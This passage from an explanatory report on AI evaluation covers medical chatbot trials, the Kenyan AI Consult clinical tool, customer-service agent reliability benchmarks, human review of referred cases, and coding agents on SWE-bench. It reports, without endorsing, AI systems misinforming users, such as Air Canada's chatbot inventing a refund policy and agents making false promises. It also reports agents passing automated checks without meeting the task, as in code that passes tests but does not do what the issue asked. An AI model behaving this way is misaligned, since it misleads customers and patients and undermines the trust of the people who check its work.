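The second drop, of at least 31 points for GPT-4o, came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. The three chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. If they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions, about 34% would have been correct, so they could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant said they trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

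### The control group's answers

People without a chatbot were more likely to name a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Fewer than 34.5% of chatbot users succeeded, so the success rate without a chatbot was at most about 48%. People without a chatbot were also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

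The choice of service probably matters more, because someone with a bleed around the brain needs a hospital whether or not they can name the condition. The chatbots made no detectable difference to this choice. Across all four groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for blind guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models also did worse on this question when they worked alone, with GPT-4o choosing the right service 64.7% of the time and the three models averaging 56.3%.

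The people who used GPT-4o did not seem to notice that it hadn't helped. In a survey afterwards, they were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. A developer relying on user opinion would have concluded that the product worked.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. They picked 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans.

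The models scored higher on the exam questions than participants did at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the right answer. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not have used the exam to predict which illnesses would cause users trouble.

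The writer of an exam question has already chosen the important findings, put them in medical language and, in a multiple-choice exam, listed the possible answers. A patient at home has to do the first two without training. The exam is therefore a reasonable test of medical knowledge but has poor construct validity as a test of how well a chatbot advises patients.

In the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with the language model GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three chatbots. Developers like this method because it produces whole conversations cheaply and puts nobody at risk.

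The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%. The models alone had named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, so the simulation reproduced some of the loss. But the simulated patients did better than real users, and their results were a poor guide to which scenarios real users found hard. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line relating real users' accuracy to simulated patients' accuracy across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose together, point for point, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service.

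The simulated patients were also far more consistent than real people. Ten of them tried each of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, and in 26 combinations either all ten chose the right service or none did. This is probably because a language model can restate a written scenario fully and clearly every time, while people forget details, misjudge what matters or start with a theory of their own.

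The experiment used only one simulated patient, with one set of instructions, so another simulation might do better. To build a better one, developers would need to learn what real patients leave out, then check the simulation against more real patients.

### How many benchmarks have this weakness

Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford trial, also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of how well language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Almost all of the benchmark articles had a weakness in at least one area.

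| | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they measure | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that they measure that ability | 53.4% |
| Compare the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use statistics to show how uncertain the scores are | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were also contested, because researchers disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean. And 38.2% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or from exams for people. The review gives the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model would handle larger numbers. A medical exam has a similar limitation as a test of chatbots, because the examiners can assume that future doctors will learn to question patients elsewhere.

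The review covers benchmarks of every kind, drawn from conference papers published up to 2024, so its percentages may not hold for medical benchmarks or newer ones. The experts' judgements were also debatable, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a variant of kappa. Still, fewer than a third of the benchmarks were compared with any more realistic setting, so a buyer can't assume that a published benchmark has been compared with real users as the Oxford team did.

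### Newer models and real illness

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. More medical knowledge alone can't fix much of what went wrong, because GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario. To do better, a newer chatbot would have to get more information out of its users and make the right answer easier to recognise. Newer models may well be better at both, but exam scores don't measure either ability.

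*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) examines these skills without real patients. It argues that chatbots need to take a history as doctors do, by questioning the patient until the problem is clear. It cites a classic study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper tests models similar to those in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on whether they ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans. However, it relies on the Oxford trial for evidence about the public.

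*PSEBench* (2026) tests newer models on a different task, sorting hospitals' reports of safety incidents. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both judged the reports accurately, but GPT-5 almost never escalated the ambiguous ones. A model can therefore score well on fixed questions and still behave poorly when information is missing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests this may happen because training teaches a model to continue the text it is given but not to detect missing information.

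These papers suggest that the problem has continued since the 2024 models, but they don't measure how often people get the right answer with a current chatbot. The Oxford percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for today's products or for chatbots built specifically for health advice.

The participants were also acting out a scenario. A real patient can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to keep asking than someone earning £2.25. But a real patient may be frightened or in pain, and doesn't have a written list of symptoms to copy from, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse.

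The scoring probably exaggerated the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and wrong ones weren't penalized, so longer lists were more likely to succeed. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, while a model working alone could list several, as doctors do when they consider what might be wrong.

The control group could search the web, so the trial compares chatbots with ordinary searching rather than with no help. That is the right comparison for a British patient choosing between them, but it may not apply where people have no equivalent of the National Health Service website. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, warns in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The transcripts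 support her warning, but the chatbot users chose the right service about as often as the control group.

### The same model in a Kenyan clinic

GPT-4o has also been tested with trained users. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses the model in a tool called AI Consult. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow offers advice that the officer can ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the final decision.

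WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The alert was useful because the boy's heart rate was already in his record and Njeri knew how to examine him. A parent asking a chatbot about a stuffy nose would probably not have mentioned his heart rate.

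The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Penda's own quality team checked 99 usable cases and found no unsafe advice. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*).

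At that rate, a sample of 99 cases would almost never show no problems by chance. The panel may have been stricter, since it considered 78 of the 115 recommendations minor concerns. Major concerns appeared in 2.5% of records, and at that rate a sample of 99 would have none about 8% of the time. Either way, Penda's small internal check was too reassuring.

Officers carried 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations into their final notes, at least in part, which suggests some automation bias. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result. The tool reduced or removed a risk in 118 cases. In 62% of all visits, however, officers changed nothing in response to its advice.

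### Physicians grade the notes

The second version runs automatically. To test it, Penda randomly chose half of the clinical officers in each clinic to see its alerts. For the others, it ran without showing them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 40,000 patient visits handled by 106 officers at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

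In the first month, Penda found problems that earlier testing had missed. When many officers used the tool at once, it became so slow that advice arrived too late, and Penda had to rewrite part of the software. Officers who could see the alerts left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as those who couldn't. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help and showed each officer how they ranked against the others. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while in the silent group it stayed at about 40%.

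A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which officers had seen alerts, or that the study involved an AI tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the seven weeks after the coaching began. Its error rates were calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

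| | Errors without alerts | Errors with alerts | Relative reduction | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 0.26 |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 0.22 |

The reductions are unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is weakest for tests ordered. Even with the alerts, the physicians found a treatment error in about half of the visits. The benefit seems to depend on the coaching. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance.

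The physicians often disagreed with each other, even after training, worked examples and regular sessions for questions. Their kappa for treatment errors was 0.22, which means that two physicians gave the same verdict on only about 61% of visits, when chance alone would produce about 50%. This makes the error rates hard to trust, but since the physicians didn't know which group they were grading, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

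A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages officers to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters in the group with alerts and 490 in the silent group. If two officers each told a patient when to come back, but only one wrote it down, the other would get a worse grade for the same care.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the notes. The grades from one of them, GPT-4.1, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. They acknowledge that the difference may be because officers had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly.

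Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with alerts said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the silent group. The difference could easily be chance, and only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

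Following the system's alerts might have prevented one death in each group. In the silent group, a young adult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the system raised several red warnings that the officer could not see. In the other group, the system recommended oxygen for an infant, but it isn't clear whether the officer saw the warning.

### Counting treatment failures

To test whether AI decision support helped patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It took place at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days,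 which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unexpected emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The "23% decrease" in treatment failures that WEMU reported comes from this adjusted figure.

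The adjustment was sensible because the clinics did not split evenly between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the control group, so if treatment failed more often among its patients, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. But a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of benefit, and the interval is also consistent with no effect.

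The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduces treatment failures. Its designers had planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a large reduction to expect from a tool that gives advice. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

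The clearest improvement was again in the notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But officers could copy parts of the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care.

The six physicians on the trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice safe or mostly safe in 918 cases and unsafe to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 634 of those it had rated the advice safe or mostly safe. The officers' most common mistake in this trial was probably to disregard some or all of a good warning.

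## Customer-service agents: repeated attempts and referral to a person

A customer-service agent acts on its own decisions, unlike the AI tool in the Kenyan clinics, which gave advice to a clinical officer who decided what to do with it. An *agent* here is a language model connected to software tools that let it look up an order, change a booking or pay a refund during a conversation. If it pays the wrong refund, the money may be gone before anyone notices. A company testing an agent needs to know how often it gets a request right, whether it would get the same request right again, and which requests it should pass to a member of staff.

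### A customer, a database and a rulebook

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark around two imaginary businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each task runs as follows:

1. A second language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see.
2. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in the company's database and consults its rulebook.
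3. The agent uses its tools to change the database, for example by cancelling an order or rebooking a flight.
4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left behind, and checks that the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she wants whichever saves her more money and wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns only the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

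Each task has only one correct final database, so nobody has to mark the conversations. But Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass after processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's rules. An agent that gave both amounts and then made a false promise could also pass, because the program checks only for the required facts.

A chatbot's false promise can cost a company money even when the chatbot changes nothing in any database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused the refund because its policy didn't allow one. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but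 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

People wrote the customers' instructions and the correct actions for τ-bench before the test began. They also ran GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at least 40 times on each shop task to look for instructions that could lead to more than one correct result. To save time, they could make the answer key by copying and editing an agent's actions. This risks biasing the key towards the agent's choices, a milder form of the problem with GPT-4's suggested labels, which pulled the crowdworkers' answers towards the model's own.

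No real customers take part in τ-bench. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for service agents, also uses a simulated customer and needs no people during the test. Simulation makes it easy to repeat a conversation many times, but the simulated patients in the Oxford chatbot trial were far more consistent than real people. In one shop task, τ-bench's simulated customer accepted a lamp without checking that it had the requested features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers also have a wide range of skills and that the agent has to cope with all of them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that real customers make the same mistakes as a language model, or make them as often.

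### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks on average. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task. The second always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. A tester who runs each task once will probably give them similar scores.

Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* to tell such agents apart. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The erratic agent has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%, while the steady agent scores 90% for any number of attempts.

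| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds in both of two attempts (pass^2) | 81% | 90% |
| Succeeds in all of eight attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| Succeeds once and fails once in two attempts | 18% | 0% |
| Succeeds at least once in two attempts | 99% | 90% |

Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

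pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so its pass^2 on that task is 0.6.

If 1,000 customers each make one request, either agent will serve about 900 of them. The difference matters when the company tries to deal with the other 100. The steady agent's failures might all be requests to exchange two items at once, and then the company can fix that procedure or send those requests to staff. The erratic agent's failures have no pattern. A tester might investigate the tasks that failed on Monday and find that they work on Tuesday, while others have stopped working. Customers with identical requests would also get different answers, which is hard to defend when the request is for a refund.

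The erratic agent is better when it can try again without doing harm. Programmers can run an agent several times and keep a version that passes their tests, so they often use a different measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance, and a cancelled flight may be impossible to restore.

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 study, completed 61% of the shop tasks on average. Its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was just under 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it had either always completed or always failed each task. The model was therefore reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on many others.

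The average also didn't show how much GPT-4o's success depended on the rulebook. When the researchers removed the rulebook, its success rate fell only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks, but from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent can follow a company's written policy. A business with unusual rules would learn more from the airline tasks.

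### Testing four parts of reliability

GPT-4o is now an old model. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and divided reliability into four dimensions with 12 measures in total.

| Dimension | Question | How they tested it |
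|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Five paraphrases of every request, changed data formats and simulated faults |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to be wrong? | A request to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Does it break rules, and how much harm could that do? | A language model that reviewed the record of each task |

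The study used τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. The paraphrases imitated real typing, with abbreviations, missing words and small errors.

The measure of outcome consistency starts with *p*, the share of runs in which the agent completes a particular task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

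A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent has *p* = 0.9 on every task, so its consistency is (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. The steady agent has *p* = 1 on nine tasks and *p* = 0 on the tenth, so its consistency is 1.

An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so this measure isn't enough to show that an agent is reliable. The benefits chatbot, for example, was unreliable even though it consistently left out the deadline. Running each task only five times also makes the erratic agent look more consistent than it is. It has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs of a task, which would give that task a perfect score. Its measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

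### What has improved

Overall reliability improved only slightly over about two years of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks are more structured, which makes consistent behaviour easier.

Consistency was the weakest area. All the models often failed tasks that they had completed on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computing they used varied widely between runs. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. But a weak model can also be consistent because it always fails, so this isn't a reason to prefer a small model.

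Most models coped well with faults and changed data formats in the robustness tests. But the fault test was mild, so the high scores are weak evidence that an agent could handle a real outage. The test program gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, the program then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it reports a failure to the agent. Only about 2% of calls would still fail (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

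Rewording the request caused more trouble than these faults did. Most of the leading models performed almost as well on τ-bench when requests were reworded, but several did much worse on GAIA. An airline agent has few tools, so it may still choose the right one after slightly misreading a request, whereas the same misreading on the open web can start a completely different search.

One aspect of predictability, calibration, improved. An agent is *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were much better calibrated than older ones, although most remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Even a calibrated agent's confidence may not distinguish its successes from its failures. The erratic agent could state 90% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated, but staff couldn't use its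 confidence to find its mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this second ability with the AUC, calculated as for the sepsis alert. The ability had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were more accurate on the tasks they were most confident about than on tasks chosen at random, and their advantage was modest.

The newest models were also safer. They broke the airline's rules much less often, and most violations were minor. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers kept safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes serious harm the other 1% could still have a high average.

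### Faulty tasks

The Princeton team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. An earlier study by Cuadron and others had found errors in the other 24, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answers in the answer key. These errors meant an agent could do what the customer wanted and still be marked as failing. Coding benchmarks have had similar faults.

All the models scored higher on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50. GPT-4o's original 35% on the airline tasks, like other published scores based on the full set, was therefore probably too low. Calibration also improved, because a faulty answer key makes a confident agent with a correct answer look overconfident. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. This makes sense for consistency, since an agent that gives the same correct answer five times gets a perfect consistency score even if it is marked wrong every time.

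Removing the faulty tasks left only 26, so each is worth almost four percentage points. Running each task five times doesn't add more kinds of customer request. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a narrow range of what agents do. They also tried only one *scaffold* (the software that connects the model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might give different results. Where they could, they set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the agents may be less consistent in products that use other settings. The language model that judged safety can also make mistakes.

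### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

Reliability needs its own measures because two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the erratic and steady agents. One objection is that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues say this is true only at perfect accuracy, where an agent completes every task and is therefore consistent by definition, and that current agents are far from reaching it on realistic tasks.

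The objection is a little stronger than their reply suggests, because high accuracy limits inconsistency well before it reaches 100%. An agent with 90% average success can have a pass^8 as low as 43%, but the minimum rises to 92% at 99% average success and to 99% at 99.9%. If capability keeps rising on a fixed set of tasks, much of the inconsistency has to disappear.

A company has to decide whether to use an agent it can buy now, and its customers will make requests that no benchmark contains. At a 99% success rate, an airline with 10,000 conversations a day would have 100 failures a day, and it would want to know whether they were concentrated in one type of booking or could affect any customer. Even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't show how the agent handles reworded requests or outages unless the benchmark includes them.

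### The arithmetic of referral

How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether anyone checks its work. In τ-bench, agents can transfer the customer to human staff, but the final database has to match the answer key, so an agent that hands over a difficult refund fails the task. Pan and colleagues argue instead that a system behaves reliably when it refers a case to a person rather than inventing an answer. This seems right for a single difficult case, but if every referral counted as a success, an agent could get a perfect score by referring everyone.

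A company can avoid both problems by counting what happens after the referral. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give a formula for this:

overall success = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of cases the agent handles alone, *a* is its success rate on those cases, and *h* is the reviewers' success rate on the cases the agent refers to them.

Suppose an agent would get 800 of 1,000 requests right on its own. The company refers 300 of them to staff, who resolve 90% correctly. The result depends on which 300 it refers:

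| How the company picks the 300 | Agent's errors among them | Correct without review (of 700) | Correct after review (of 300) | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a signal that finds most of the errors | 150 | 650 | 270 | 92% |
| At random | 60 | 560 | 270 | 83% |
| By a signal that finds none of the errors | 0 | 500 | 270 | 77% |

In the last row, the company would have done better without review, because the staff spent their time on 300 requests that the agent had already got right and introduced 30 mistakes.

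Reviewers may also succeed less often when the signal is good, because they then see mostly difficult cases. If they resolved only 70% of the 300 requests in the first row, overall success would drop from 92% to 86%. They might also accept the agent's wrong answers, as many radiologists did in the mammography experiments.

The same formula shows why the steady agent is easier to supervise. If the company knows which tenth of requests the agent always fails and refers those to staff who are right 90% of the time, overall success is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 90%, or 99%. If nothing distinguishes the erratic agent's failures from its successes, the agent will be right on 90% of the requests it keeps and the staff will be right on 90% of the rest, so overall success stays at 90% however many requests the company refers.

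### What READY measured and what it assumed

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, applied the formula to 16 AI agents, using 750 cases from clinical audit rather than customer service. Each agent read a patient's hospital record and answered a question, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also stated its confidence as a percentage.

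For each agent, the researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold below which a case would go to a person. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other 375 cases. An agent qualified if the researchers could be 95% confident that its overall success rate was at least 76%. This is stricter than requiring an average of 76%, so GLM-5.2 did not qualify even though it averaged 76.2%.

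The researchers measured the agents' accuracy and stated confidence, and the share of cases below the threshold. No clinician reviewed the referred cases as part of the study, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right.

Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review. The third row below is calculated from the published figures and the formula.

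| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review (first half of cases) | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases referred (second half) | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on cases not referred | 84% | 78% |
| Overall success, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success at which the agent still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The two models looked equal on accuracy alone, but Sonnet 5 needed less review and still had higher overall success because its confidence better predicted its mistakes.

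The amount of review is only a rough measure, because agents tend to output a few round percentages and the threshold has to fall between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and it qualified only when the researchers referred every case to a person.

The assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time also limits overall success. Overall success is a weighted average of the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps (*a*) and the reviewers' accuracy (*h*), so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. No agent reached 90% accuracy on the cases it kept at any threshold the researchers tried, so more review couldn't raise overall success above 90%. Even a target of 85% required every agent to refer more than 90% of its cases. An organisation that needs 95% would have to find better reviewers or a better agent.

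A large part of the result therefore depends on an assumed reviewer success rate of 90%, which nobody measured. Almost 27 percentage points of Sonnet 5's 85.6% come from cases that reviewers are assumed to get right. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and publish the lowest reviewer success rate at which each agent would still qualify. At 85%, GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3 would no longer qualify. A hospital could check the assumed rate fairly cheaply by having clinicians review a sample of the referred cases, with a separate panel setting the correct answers.

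### How much a person still has to check

In *The Checking Problem* (2026), independent researcher Prerit Ahuja asks how much output a person must check to keep the remaining errors below 1%. He tested four language models on six kinds of financial paperwork, such as extracting fees from fund documents and checking whether an account balances. He ran each task three times under three sets of instructions, which made 72 combinations of model, task and instructions.

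A single good run was a poor guide to reliability. Of the 72 combinations, 57 got every part of a case right in one run, but only 32 also met his standards for sustained accuracy, repeatable answers, genuine citations and informative confidence. Poor accuracy contributed to 22 of the 25 failures, and the other three combinations failed only because they gave different answers to the same input.

To calculate the amount of checking, Ahuja assumed that a reviewer starts with the answers in which the model is least confident. He chose the cut-off on half of the cases and applied it to the rest:

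| Instructions to the model | Share of output to check | Remaining errors stayed within 1% | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 100% | 20 of 20 combinations | 9.7 seconds |
| Also cite sources and state confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Also check its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Reviewers had to check everything in the plain version because, without a stated confidence, they had no way to decide what to skip. Asking for sources and confidence roughly halved the checking, but there were too many errors in three of the 20 combinations. Having the model check itself nearly doubled the time again and reduced the checking only a little further. Ahuja presents self-checking as the only version that broke the error limit, but it stayed within the limit in 16 combinations, just one fewer than the version that asked for sources and confidence.

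Many evaluators choose the cut-off after seeing where the errors are, which would make the burden look smaller here. A reviewer of the plain version would then need to check only 37.5% of the output. A company can't choose its cut-off this way on new work.

The study is small, and Ahuja set the pass marks himself. Most of his documents were artificial and tidier than real ones. The calculation seems to assume that reviewers correct every error they look at, a more generous assumption than the 90% in the clinical audit. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers while a third got a perfect score by making the same mistake as the key. Ahuja noticed the error only because the result looked implausible.

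A customer-service company can't simply copy either of these arrangements. Stated confidence was at least somewhat useful for the audit cases, but for most models it was no better than chance at identifying mistakes in τ-bench's airline tasks. Referring requests to a person by type or refund size may work better than asking the agent how sure it is.

The timing also differs. The audit agents finished their work before anyone decided whether to review it, so Chatrath and colleagues could try many thresholds on the same saved answers. A customer-service agent has to refer the request before it pays the refund, and the transfer changes the rest of the conversation. The customer may have to wait or explain the problem again, and may give up. To measure *h* in that setting, the company has to run the test with its own staff answering the transferred calls.

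## Coding agents: passing the tests and passing a maintainer's review

A coding agent's mistakes are usually easier to stop than a wrong refund, because programmers already check one another's work before it takes effect. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits with a description. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads it and either merges it into the program or asks for changes. Coding agents now submit pull requests too, so researchers can compare the changes that pass automatic tests with those a maintainer would accept.

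### How SWE-bench marks a change

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, became a standard measure of coding agents. Its problems come from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each problem began as an *issue*, a report of a bug or a request for a feature, which a person later resolved with a pull request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the marking works:

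1. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It can't see the tests.
2. The agent edits the code.
3. A program runs tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix.
4. The program also runs tests that passed on the old code, to check that the edits haven't broken anything else.
5. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

Many problems in the original set were too vague or had tests that were too specific. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as a smaller set called SWE-bench Verified.

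The tests check what the code does when it runs, but not whether another programmer can understand it, whether it has documentation, or whether it duplicates something the project already has. They also don't check whether the agent wrote its own tests, which would fail if a later edit undid the fix. A maintainer cares about all of these because she may have to look after the code for years.

### Reading the code as well as running it

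METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review on a small scale. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's work passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none was good enough for a maintainer to merge as it stood.

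| Problem with the agent's work | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not do what the issue asked | 1 | 11 |
| Has too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Lacks proper documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 that needed it |
| Breaks rules on formatting or data types | 3 | 8 |
| Is otherwise hard to read or maintain | 2 | 7 |

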